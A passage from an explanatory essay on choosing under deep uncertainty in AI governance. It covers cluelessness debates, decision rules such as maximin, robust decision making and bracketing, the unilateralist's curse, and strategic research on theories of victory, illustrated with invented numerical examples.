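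Ben West, in a 2026 essay, accepts the inference but thinks we can quantify it. He treats many reversals as failures to think something through. For example, someone who knows that people who give up beef eat more chicken, and that this means more animals in factory farms, could work out that a campaign against beef might do harm without learning anything new. On this view, unawareness is a lack of thinking time, and a person can estimate how much their answer would change if they thought for longer.

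Let *v* be your present estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let *R* be the total squared change you expect in that estimate if you go on thinking. A rational person can't predict the direction of those changes, since otherwise they would already have made them. A standard result, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the chance that unlimited thinking would reverse the verdict:

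P(reversal) ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + v² ÷ R).

If *v* is 3 and *R* is 1, the chance is at most 10%. If *v* is 1 and *R* is 4, the limit is 80%, which offers little reassurance.

West uses chess as an example. A beginner sees a bishop move that wins a pawn, but a stronger player notices a pin that makes the move a blunder. The chess program Stockfish determines when to stop looking ahead partly by how often its preferred move has changed. In West's illustration, the preferred move changes on the 16th round of search, and the search continues. The move changes back on the 18th round, and the search stops on the 20th because the move has stayed the same for three rounds.

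People can stop in the same way only if the changes shrink. West thinks they do, because we tend to consider what seems most important first. For example, with the invented figures used earlier for Bostrom's series of arguments about nanotechnology, the running total went from +10 to −5, +3 and −1, so the changes were 15, 8 and 4, each about half the size of the last. If that pattern continued, the next changes would be 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and their squares would add up to about 5.3. With the present total of −1, the chance of another reversal would be at most 84%. If the total had settled at −6, the chance would be at most about 13%. So a verdict based on a total near zero is still unsafe, even when each new argument matters less than the last.

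According to DiGiovanni's 2025 essays, this kind of extrapolation works only if the considerations we have found are a fair sample of the ones we haven't, and we have reasons to doubt that. We tend to notice considerations that our friends discuss or that we enjoy thinking about, and a community can inherit its founders' blind spots. West's formula also requires a single number for *R*, and DiGiovanni would say that our evidence supports only a wide range. If *R* could be anything from 1 to 100 and *v* is 3, the limit on the chance of reversal is between 10% and 92%.

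West acknowledges that Stockfish's developers tuned its stopping rule using knowledge of chess, and that we have no comparable knowledge about doing good. He also says his method covers only what people could work out from facts they already have. He thinks the most convincing past reversals came from facts people didn't have at the time, and the medieval longtermist's ignorance of modern science seems to be an example. If so, West has an answer to the charge that we reason too carelessly to trust our conclusions, but not to the larger problem of missing facts.

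### The 2026 essay competition

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, held a competition for replies to DiGiovanni, which drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, awarded three main prizes and shortlisted West's and Buhler's essays, but withheld a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive solution or critique. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges' minds had "not been significantly changed". The judges knew the arguments unusually well, but all three had already published work sympathetic to cluelessness, so their verdict is only modest evidence that the argument withstands the replies.

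The winner, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley, 2026), accepts ranges of probabilities and argues that they still allow some comparisons. Suppose you take two probability distributions seriously (the values are invented).

| Action | Value on the first distribution | Value on the second |
|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −10 |
| B | −10 | +10 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
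| Toss a coin between A and B | 0 | 0 |

Neither A nor B is better than C on both distributions. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B is better than C on both, so we are justified in preferring the coin toss to C. If there are real cases like this, the conclusion that we can never justifiably prefer one action to another is false.

Clifton admired the argument but said it did not yet move him much. It can rule out options like C, which are best on no distribution, but it gives little support to those that remain. The option to "keep working for a relatively responsible AI lab" might be best on one distribution but terrible on another, where leaving to campaign for a pause would be better. He also doubted that people can tell in practice which of their options are like C.

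Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, criticized the maximality rule because a single distribution that ranks two actions differently can prevent a verdict, even if a thousand others rank them the same way. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. One formula in the essay divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. An action worth between −1 and +9 units, compared with doing nothing, would score 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, while one worth between −5 and +5 would score 0. Clifton thought the edges of our ranges were too fuzzy for such scores to mean much. That is a fair criticism of the exact figure, but the same fuzziness makes it hard to say whether a range includes zero, which maximality depends on. The other second-place essay defended a way of setting aside effects that we can't compare.

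DiGiovanni says he is relatively confused about the normative premise and about whether we should always form a best guess, and he expects criticism of those points to be the most useful. What we should do in practice depends on which premise fails. People who reject the normative premise think it is enough to count the effects they can judge, so they should arguably prioritize present-day problems. People who think we should always form a best guess about total consequences have to include every strange consideration they can find and choose whichever action comes out ahead.

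Jane could still take the job at DeepMind if DiGiovanni is right, but he would want her to be honest about why. She might believe that she has weighed the consequences and that the job is good in expectation. Or she might have no idea what an idealised version of herself would recommend, and take the job because nobody has offered her anything better. She would act the same either way, but he thinks she would be more open to changing her mind in the second case if something better came along.

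## How should one choose when the sign stays unclear?

Jane has to give DeepMind an answer even if she can't compare her options. Similarly, a government considering a slowdown of AI development has to decide before it knows how its rivals will respond. Philosophers and policy analysts have proposed several rules for choosing in such cases, but the rules give different answers even when a government has only three options and one unknown. The invented figures in the table are percentage points added to the chance of a good long-run outcome.

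| Option | Rivals would join a slowdown | Rivals would not join |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI development | +6 | −4 |
| Build the state's capacity to monitor AI | +2 | +1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The slowdown does harm if rivals refuse to join, because less careful developers then take the lead. Monitoring helps a little whether or not rivals are willing to join, and slightly more if they are, because inspectors could then check that everyone keeps to an agreement.

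If *p* is the chance that rivals would join, the expected values are

slowdown: 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4

monitoring: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

The slowdown comes out ahead when 9*p* is more than 5, so *p* has to exceed 5/9, or about 56%.

Someone unwilling to estimate *p* could use *maximin*, which selects the option with the least bad worst case. The worst cases are −4 for the slowdown, +1 for monitoring and 0 for doing nothing, so maximin selects monitoring. Another rule, *minimax regret*, selects the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available option. The maximum shortfall is 4 points for monitoring (if rivals would join a slowdown), 5 for the slowdown (if they would not) and 6 for doing nothing, so this rule also selects monitoring.

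Now suppose the evidence supports only a range for *p*, from 0.4 to 0.7. The slowdown is worth between 0 and +3 points, and monitoring between +1.4 and +1.7. Monitoring is better by 1.4 points if *p* is 0.4 and worse by 1.3 if *p* is 0.7, so we can't rank the two. But monitoring is better than doing nothing whatever *p* is, so a government that trusts the figures for monitoring can still rule out inaction.

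### Acting on a best guess

The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, recommends maximising expected value even when the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes his advice to "do your best with probabilities and values". If a government's best guess for *p* is 60%, the slowdown is worth +2 points and monitoring +1.6, so a government following this advice would choose the slowdown.

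An option can be best on one estimate and poor on another that fits the evidence just as well. When *p* is 40%, the slowdown has an expected value of 0 and monitoring has one of +1.4. The payoffs are guesses too. If a refusal by rivals would make the outcome 8 points worse instead of 4, the slowdown is the better choice only when *p* is above 69%. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a critique of longtermist methods, accepts expected value calculations for comparing well-evidenced global health charities but objects to relying on them for the long term.

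Shulman and Lewis would still want the government to settle on a number. Writing it down would let critics challenge it, though it could still be inaccurate.

### Guarding against the worst

Maximin ignores probabilities, so it doesn't require an estimate of them. A government using it would choose monitoring even if it were 99% sure that rivals would join, even though the slowdown's expected value would then be about +5.9 points and monitoring's about +2.

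Maximin often gives no answer in real decisions because every option has the same worst case. Human extinction could follow a slowdown, a monitoring programme or inaction. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a related point about the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids anything not proved safe. Restricting AI might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a system that would have averted a nuclear war or a pandemic.

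Minimax regret has a different weakness. Suppose an official adds a fourth option, a total shutdown of AI research, worth +8 points if rivals would join and −20 if they would not. Monitoring could now fall 6 points short of the best option, while the slowdown could still fall only 5 points short, so an official following the rule would switch from monitoring to the slowdown. The official would not choose the shutdown itself, because it could fall 21 points short. Monitoring and the slowdown are worth the same as before, so it is hard to see why the shutdown should affect the choice between them.

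### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed *robust decision making* around 2000. The method tests policies in a very large number of simulated futures to find out where each one fails. One of its developers, Robert Lempert, thinks the usual way of advising governments relies too much on prediction. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions when experts and officials are both sure to be surprised.

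Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate it with a 2000 study in which David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidize clean technology in addition to taxing carbon.

1. They built a model of an economy in which many different people and firms choose how to use energy, and those choices affect what others do later.
2. They picked three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
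3. They set a plausible range for each unknown. Some quantities were well known, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industry. Others, such as the effect of energy prices on growth, could lie anywhere within a range. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations to represent the huge number possible.
4. They identified the five unknowns that mattered most to the decision, varied those and held the others at their averages. In each simulated future they recorded how far each policy fell short of the best one.
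5. They looked for the conditions under which each policy did well. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and if either the new technologies had large economies of scale or people learned about them by using them.
6. They searched the full set of possibilities for cases that contradicted these findings. Analysts who find such cases can revise the policies and run the analysis again.

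The result shows the conditions under which each policy works. In the invented example, the government's choice depends on whether *p* is above or below 5/9, so nobody needs to settle whether *p* is 20% or 30%.

Revising the options may be even more useful. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes how planners analysing flood defences could find wall designs that nobody had considered. Similarly, officials might notice that the slowdown fails only when rivals refuse to join, and propose a conditional slowdown that begins once rivals have committed. Suppose this is worth +5 points if rivals would join and +0.5 if they would not. Its expected value is 0.5 + 4.5*p*, which is higher than that of monitoring or an immediate slowdown for every *p* between 0.4 and 0.7. The government would then not need a more precise estimate of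 *p*.

Some people have proposed applying robust decision making to AI governance, but there is little sign that anyone has carried out a full analysis. Girven describes related exercises at RAND, in which policymakers, researchers and people from industry spend two hours responding to an imagined crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. RAND has run 52 of them, using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. The exercises are meant to prepare for such crises, and one could well reveal that no agency has a plan or the authority to act. Unlike 1,611 simulations, though, 52 exercises can't map the conditions under which a policy fails.

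Robust decision making is harder to apply to AI than to climate policy because it needs a model to generate possible futures. Climate researchers know a lot of the relevant physics, but nobody has a comparable model of how governments would bargain over superintelligence. If a model is wrong about that bargaining, all the futures it generates may share the mistake. Mogensen and Thorstad add that there is little evidence that the method improves long-run results, since it is too new for anyone to have observed them.

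### Choosing what is good enough

Robust decision making can stop after showing how each option performs under different conditions, leaving the choice to officials. But its developers often recommend *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the option that does well enough across the widest range of possible futures or probabilities.

To apply it to the invented table, the government has to decide how large a gain is good enough. The next table shows how much of the range of *p* from 0.4 to 0.7 meets each standard, with every value weighted equally.

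| Smallest acceptable gain | Slowdown | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 100% | 100% |
| +1 point | 67% | 100% |
| +1.5 points | 50% | 67% |
| +2 points | 33% | 0% |

Monitoring wins if the government would be content with +1 or +1.5 points, and the slowdown wins if it wants +2. The choice therefore depends on the standard, which the rule doesn't set.

One could instead choose the option that is *best* across the widest range. Mogensen and Thorstad explain the problem with this rule by comparing probabilities to voters. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone. If someone splits the subsidy plan into two versions, its supporters may divide 30% to 30%, and the tax alone wins. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one version would also vote for the other.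 Vote splitting matters here because analysts can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

The advantage disappears if the standard for "acceptable" changes with the list of options. Much of RAND's work uses such a standard, counting a policy as satisfactory when it falls only slightly short of the best one available. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard. They point out that a runaway greenhouse effect that no policy could have prevented would still be a catastrophe, even though nobody would have fallen short of the best available result.

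A harder problem is that saying the slowdown is acceptable in 67% of the range requires weighting the values of *p*, and equal weights look a lot like probabilities. Averaging over the range gives a single estimate of 55%, at which monitoring is worth +1.55 points and the slowdown +1.5. The government would then be maximising expected value after all, using a probability it had said the evidence couldn't supply.

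Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that if the evidence supports only a range, no value in it is the correct one, so a share of the range isn't the chance of being right. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. The reply also does little to help analysts who count simulated futures, because exactly one future will happen.

### Keeping options open

Another response is to postpone the choice, which has *option value*, the benefit of keeping choices open until more is known. If *p* is 50%, the best immediate choice in the table is monitoring, at +1.5 points. A government that could first find out what its rivals would do would slow down if they were willing (+6) and monitor if they were not (+1), for an average of +3.5. The chance to find out is therefore worth 2 points, the difference between the two averages.

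That assumes the slowdown would work as well later as it does now. If *p* is 70%, slowing down immediately is worth +3. Waiting is better only if a later slowdown with willing rivals would still be worth at least about +3.9, which means it can lose only about a third of its value in the meantime. AI can progress a lot in a year, so the slowdown might easily lose more than that.

Winter and Bullock want governments to keep their options open by building the capacity to regulate AI while avoiding heavy rules for now. They assume that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that it will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. They recommend that companies report on their most advanced models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that governments test models and share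 what they learn.

Winter and Bullock also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. A California bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A few months later, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the worry about giving unaccountable officials so much power, but think the flexibility is worth some of that risk.

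Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they write, a 5% chance of helping with so important a transition would justify the cost many times over. This argument leaves out the chance that the measure does harm. If it also has a 5% chance of doing equally great harm, its expected benefit is zero even before subtracting its cost. Winter and Bullock do tell governments to avoid counterproductive measures, but officials can follow that advice only if they know which measures those are.

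Winter and Bullock say their policies would place only "negligible burdens" on companies, which is plausible for reporting. By their account, a federal rule that the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The larger downside may be that governments put off stricter rules. Winter and Bullock warn that regulations are hard to change once they exist, but adding them later can also be hard if companies grow richer and more influential in the meantime.

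RAND has published a similar strategy for national security. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than focus on winning the race to AGI or restrict its pace. The aim is for US leaders to avoid disaster and keep as many choices as possible. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues for putting resilience at the centre of national AI strategy.

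Resilience seems useful whoever is ahead, but it also lets a country attack at less risk to itself, and rivals may not believe that its intentions are defensive. If they respond by arming faster, the strategy could make war more likely. It also offers little to people whose main fear is that developers will lose control of AI, because it doesn't change the pace of development.

### Leaving the choice to later decision-makers

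People who can't tell what to do now can also save money, train experts or do research so that someone better informed can decide later. Suppose *p* is 50% again, and our successors will share our aims and know whether rivals would join. Their choice would be worth +3.5 points on average, compared with +1.5 for the best choice we can make today. A lock-in could happen before they get to choose, so leaving the choice to them is better only if they have more than a 43% chance of making it (1.5 ÷ 3.5).

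Anyone who enlarges a movement or gains influence in a government creates power that others may one day use. Those others may have different aims, like the people who responded to early warnings about AI by founding companies to build it. The attention that a growing movement or new influence attracts can also provoke opposition.

Saving money or doing research quietly seems safer, because fewer people respond to it. DiGiovanni argues that even this could backfire. For example, others might copy the saver and miss an urgent opportunity, or the research might lead its author towards a worse project. Both the dangers and the benefits seem small for one person with a savings account, but they could be large for a fund with billions of dollars.

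### Simple rules of thumb

Some people would replace these calculations with rules such as "promote peace" or "help people understand the world better". A simple argument has fewer steps that could be wrong. If each step independently has an 80% chance of being right, a two-step argument holds 64% of the time and a five-step one 33%. Mogensen and Thorstad note that simple rules sometimes predict better than complicated ones even though they use less information. Someone in 1800 who promoted peace and good institutions would probably have done some good over the next two centuries without foreseeing any of the inventions that shaped them.

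But an action can have many indirect effects, and they may matter together even if each is unlikely. Suppose an action's direct effect is worth +1 point, and it has thirty indirect effects, each with an expected value between −0.05 and +0.05. Together, the indirect effects could be worth as little as −1.5, which would make the action harmful overall. The evidence from 1800 is also limited. It shows that peace was good for people over two centuries, but it is much harder to tell whether an action improves a future that may include superintelligent AI and the settlement of space.

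Rules of thumb also conflict. The precautionary principle treats a new technology as harmful until someone proves otherwise. Winter and Bullock prefer the rule that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. Both rules have some historical support, but they lead to opposite conclusions about AI. Choosing between them requires judging whether AI is more like electricity or nuclear weapons, which takes the kind of detailed argument the rules were supposed to replace.

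### Setting aside what cannot be compared

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose *bracketing*, which means deciding based on the effects one can compare and setting the others aside. Their example is Mogensen's choice between paying for malaria nets and a sick child's wish.

In a stylised example, a donor can pay for nets, which do 10 units of good for one child, or a wish, which does 1 unit for another. Future generations get +50 units, or −100 if natural resources run out. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, and somewhere between 30% and 80% if the donor pays for nets, since saving lives may increase the population. The wish is worth 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6 units in total and the nets are worth between −60 and +15, so the two can't be ranked. But if the donor sets aside future generations, the nets are better, because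 they do 10 units of good and the wish does 1.

Bracketing treats the effects on future people as giving no reason to prefer either charity, but it doesn't require those effects to cancel out. The approach fits many people's intuition that a child's life should count for something even if we can't foresee the distant consequences of saving it.

The bottom-up version considers each affected person separately, sets aside everyone for whom we can't tell which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. The top-down version looks for the largest groups for whom we can tell which option is better, and chooses an option if it is better for all of those groups. The next table, adapted from the paper, shows why the difference matters. It gives the benefits to Ann, Ben and Cat in two situations, and we have no idea which is more likely.

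| Option | Situation 1 (Ann, Ben, Cat) | Situation 2 (Ann, Ben, Cat) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Option B does 20 units of good in either situation and option A only 11. But we can't tell which is better for Ben, or for Cat, so the bottom-up version sets both aside and chooses A because it is better for Ann. The top-down version considers all three together and chooses B, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer it. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, defends the bottom-up version as a response centred on individual people. But choosing A is certain to leave the group worse off, which is a serious drawback.

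Both versions can also rank options in a cycle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone who kept trading on those preferences could end up with something plainly worse than what they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by ruling out any plan with a step that is worse on every reasonable probability, then having people choose between the whole plans that remain. They concede that their solution may not always recommend gathering information when it should. A commenter on the online summary of *Bracketing Cluelessness* similarly pointed out that the value of information might itself be set aside.

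It is also unclear how to divide up the effects. Our actions change who will be born, so it is hard to say what an action does for a particular future person. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing the effects by region of space and time instead of by person. Different divisions of the same effects can lead to different verdicts, though, and someone could be tempted to pick the one that supports what they already want to do.

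For the government in the invented example, bracketing would give more weight to present effects. With *p* between 0.4 and 0.7, the government can't rank the slowdown and monitoring by their long-run effects. If the slowdown would also delay new medicines for people alive today and monitoring would not, that could decide the choice in favour of monitoring. Kollin and colleagues accept such results and think their theory favours near-term causes. A longtermist will object that bracketing decides the question by ignoring nearly everything at stake.

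### When anyone can act alone

All these rules are for one decision-maker. Often, though, several people could take the same action, and it happens if any one of them thinks it is a good idea. Suppose ten companies could each publish a technique that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a beneficial one. The chance that at least one publishes it is

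1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 = 65%,

even though each company judges correctly nine times out of ten. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It requires no selfishness or bias. The action depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody's estimate is far too high.

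They give a possible example from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. Other scientists could have made the same discovery, and some may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat feared a German bomb and told his colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

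Bostrom and colleagues argue that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. People can share their evidence or demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, most actions have true values between −1 and +1, and people's errors are about as large. If two people could each act, each should do so only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. People can also let someone else decide. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), shows that even leaving the decision to the tallest person would remove the bias towards action, though deferring to laws and established institutions is more realistic.

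*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse mainly affects people who fail to allow for their own mistakes, though it is often treated as a flaw in any group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people invoke the curse to stop others from doing things that might cause harm. This objection has some merit, because the same arithmetic also applies to good ideas. If an action would be beneficial but each of ten people has only a 10% chance of recognising this, there is a 65% chance that someone will take it. If a majority had to agree, it would almost never happen.

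The 65% figure also depends on the companies' mistakes being independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed study, they would be wrong together, and the chance that someone publishes would be close to 10%. Consulting each other wouldn't help much in that case. AI companies hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same papers, so the true figure is probably between 10% and 65%.

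Restraint can also be a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when any one member of a group can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If a beneficial treaty needs ten governments and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 65% chance of failing.

In the invented table, the slowdown is better than monitoring only if *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%. If five rivals all have to join, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that they all join is 59%, so the slowdown is slightly better. With a sixth rival, the chance falls to 53%, and monitoring is better.

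### Are cautious options neutral?

Monitoring did well under most of these rules because the table listed no harms from it. A real policy would also have effects missing from the table, so each rule justifies a choice about the long-run future only if some further assumption about those effects is true.

| Rule | What has to be true of effects nobody has foreseen |
|---|---|
| Best-guess expected value | They cancel out, or the guess already allows for them |
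| Maximin and minimax regret | None of them is bad enough to change the worst case or the largest regret |
| Robust decision making and robust satisficing | Policies that do well in the modelled futures also tend to do well in the others |
| Keeping options open | They become visible while there is still time to respond |
| Building capacity for later | Later decision-makers will recognise them and use their power well |
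| Rules of thumb | They resemble the effects of similar actions in the past |
| Bracketing | They give no reason to prefer any of the options |

None of these is obviously true. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument that a policy that is satisfactory in every future we can imagine is more likely to avoid catastrophe in the ones we can't, but aren't sure they endorse it. Bracketing assumes the least because it requires no forecast of unforeseen effects, but for that reason it can't show that the chosen option makes the long-run future better.

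Monitoring could plausibly do harm. Winter and Bullock discuss a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the American government will one day take over AGI development in a project like the Manhattan Project. They say such a project would go better if the government had prepared for it. But MIRI's governance team rated an American project to dominate AI as carrying a high risk of war and of losing control. Someone who agrees with that rating has reason to worry about anything that makes such a project easier to start, as monitoring might.

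As an illustration, suppose such a project would reduce the chance of a good outcome by 15 percentage points. With *p* at 50%, monitoring is worth +1.5 points. If the new capacity makes the project 10 percentage points more likely, it lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 points, which cancels the benefit. Monitoring is then no better than doing nothing, which was the only comparison in the original table that didn't depend on *p*.

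Doing nothing isn't neutral either. It scores zero in the table only because the other options are measured against it. If the government already had a monitoring programme and was deciding whether to close it, keeping the programme would be the baseline, and closing it would score −2 or −1. The consequences of having no programme would be the same, but closing it would look like the risky choice. People who say to avoid harm when in doubt usually measure harm against whatever is already happening, which in AI is rapid development by competing companies.

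Some actions have smaller unforeseen effects than others. A rule that asks five companies to report to an existing office, and that expires after two years, gives rivals little to react to and leaves little behind if it fails. A new agency with emergency powers over every large data centre might do far more good, but foreign governments would respond to it, companies would reorganise around it, and a later president would inherit it. Officials could reasonably call both "monitoring", but only the reporting rule is cautious in the sense of keeping unforeseen effects small.

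## Can research show which goals are worth pursuing?

In the hypothetical table, whether to slow AI development depends mostly on whether rivals would join. A government can't learn whether they would from a decision rule, but it might from research. In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that people working on the long-run effects of AI governance lacked *strategic clarity*. Having it means knowing which intermediate goals are good to pursue, and being sure enough to commit money and effort to them. Researchers have since tried to provide this clarity through surveys, scenarios and lists of policies.

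### Three bottlenecks

Muehlhauser wanted to give away money for AI governance faster than he could find good uses for it. He blamed three bottlenecks.

1. Very few people shared his concern for the long-run future, and fewer still had the skills and experience for AI governance. He guessed that there were a few thousand committed longtermists in the world.
2. He didn't know which intermediate goals would do enough good to justify the money, or even which would do more good than harm.
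3. Research that could answer this was hard to define and hand over to people who were not themselves thinking about the long-run future.

These problems make each other worse. If Open Philanthropy knew that tracking advanced chips was a good goal, it could pay any competent engineer or lawyer to work on it, whatever they thought about future generations. Without that knowledge, it needs people who can work out what the goal should be, and those people are scarce. Outsiders can't easily do this work because they focus on different parts of the same question. An economist hired to study the chip market might spend a year on prices and jobs and never consider whether a chip shortage would make a treaty with China more likely.

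By then Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field. They agreed on very little, and were divided on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe, whether anyone could align a superhuman system built with current methods, and which paths to disaster were most likely. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more veterans. The dispute about speed is especially awkward for a funder, because so many grants speed up or slow down AI development.

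Muehlhauser said a funder could have enough strategic clarity about a goal to spend heavily on it while experts still disagreed. But he treated the disagreement as a symptom of basic questions that are hard to settle with evidence. A field may not need everyone to follow one plan, as long as the plans don't undermine each other. For example, one group could campaign for export controls on chips while another works towards a treaty with China. Both could have a sensible account of how their work will help, and the campaign could still ruin the chances of a treaty.

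### Neglected or too hard?

Muehlhauser warned that several people, including himself, had tried to supply strategic clarity without much success. A reader who had helped governments plan for the long term replied with surprise that almost nobody had tried. The reader had looked for basic steps, such as a list of plausible goals or a comparison of options under different futures, and found very few. Staff at several research organisations had said that this work was a bottleneck, but that it was somebody else's job.

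The reader had also found it fairly easy to choose the goal of equipping key decision-makers to make good decisions about AI when the time comes. That goal led to specific policies, such as making clear who is responsible when an army buys AI software.

Muehlhauser agreed that little of this work was going on at any one time. But he said people had done a fair amount of it in private over the years, and it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. Even the goal of making governments better informed about AI lacked general support, though some of the doubters thought it unimportant rather than harmful.

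The private work is poor evidence that the problem is too hard, because outsiders couldn't correct it or build on it. The reader's success is also weak evidence that the problem is easy. Most people will agree that officials should make good decisions, but it is harder to say which decisions are good. An official who understands AI better might write a sensible testing law or launch the kind of national AI project that MIRI's governance team considers unacceptably dangerous.

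### Taking a disagreement apart

Several groups have since published work of the kind the reader wanted. Much of it begins by splitting a disputed question into parts. For example, whether slower AI progress would be safer depends on how much safety researchers learn from stronger models, how much unused computing power builds up during a slowdown, and who takes the lead. Two people can disagree about the whole question while agreeing about nearly all the parts. When Habryka and Christiano compared their numbers on ChatGPT, they roughly agreed about the money but differed over how many weeks had been lost and whether losing them was bad.

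A question whose answer would change someone's conclusion is called a *crux*. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives two examples: the pace of AI progress and how far powerful AI will upset relations between states. A person's views on the cruxes help determine which overall strategy they favour, and that strategy determines which policies they want.

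Looking for cruxes also shows which research to skip. In the invented table, the slowdown is better only if the chance that rivals would join is above 5/9, or about 56%. A study that raised the estimate from 20% to 40% would be a real advance in knowledge but wouldn't change the decision.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Someone who counts only people alive today and someone who counts all future generations may accept the same forecast and still favor opposite actions. Research can at least show them that this is why they disagree, so they don't need to argue about the forecast.

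### Theories of victory

A wider American lead in AI is hard to judge as good or bad without knowing how the United States would use it. A *theory of victory* specifies that use. Rethink Priorities defined it as the main high-level plan for how humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and achieve lasting good results.

Delaney and colleagues compare nine such plans, which they call strategic visions. The visions differ in how involved governments are, how centralised AI development is, and how states deal with each other. The report rates each vision for feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. It calls these ratings subjective. It is more useful to compare how a policy fares under each vision. For example, better cybersecurity at AI companies looks desirable under almost all of them. Increasing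 the American lead over China looks less valuable under visions that try to preserve a balance of power.

The four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* can serve as a second test of the cybersecurity goal.

| Scenario | What strong security at AI companies would do |
|---|---|
| International halt | Stop stolen models from spreading to people who might develop them further |
| US government project | Protect the American lead and keep dangerous systems from terrorists |
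| Light regulation | Slow the spread of dangerous models, except those that companies release openly |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Keep models from terrorists, but possibly also hide projects from rival governments |

Better security at AI companies is one of the most widely supported goals in AI governance, but it could do harm in the sabotage scenario, where each country holds back because its rivals can see what it is building and could disrupt it. This scenario requires security that keeps out terrorists but not foreign intelligence services. Anything stronger could end the standoff and restart the race. MIRI's team thinks the scenario carries a high risk of war anyway, so few people would leave AI companies exposed for its sake.

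Counting the visions that favour a goal is also a crude way to judge it, because the count ignores how likely each vision is and how much good or harm the goal would do under it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a goal is worth +1 point under eight visions and −10 under the ninth, and that there is a 10% chance the world is heading for the ninth. The goal's expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points, even though eight of the nine visions favour it. A goal could also do well under all nine only because the people who wrote the visions share a blind spot.

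Writing out scenarios does help with Muehlhauser's problem of defining research that outsiders can do. MIRI's agenda lists about 400 questions, some of which are ordinary technical or historical ones, such as how long a country would need to make its own AI chips, or how the government usually works with private firms on national security technology. A semiconductor engineer can study the first without having an opinion about the far future. The team admits that many of the other questions are still one or two steps away from being well-defined projects, and that it will itself make progress on only a small part of the list.

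The agenda favours an international halt and considers all three alternatives unacceptably risky. It tries to win over people who disagree by separating the halt from what it calls an *off switch*, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development if humanity ever decides to. It argues that even someone who sees no need for a halt should want the ability to call one. This is a good way to look for agreement, because people can support having the option without sharing a forecast. Some doubt remains about whether an off switch would improve the long-run future, because whoever controls it would hold a great deal of power. The agenda itself gives its preferred scenario a medium risk of harmful lock-in.

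### From doubts to a list of policies

Muehlhauser later became less doubtful. In April 2023 he published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, a list of goals he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. He recalled writing two years earlier that such goals were hard to identify, and said that much had changed since then.

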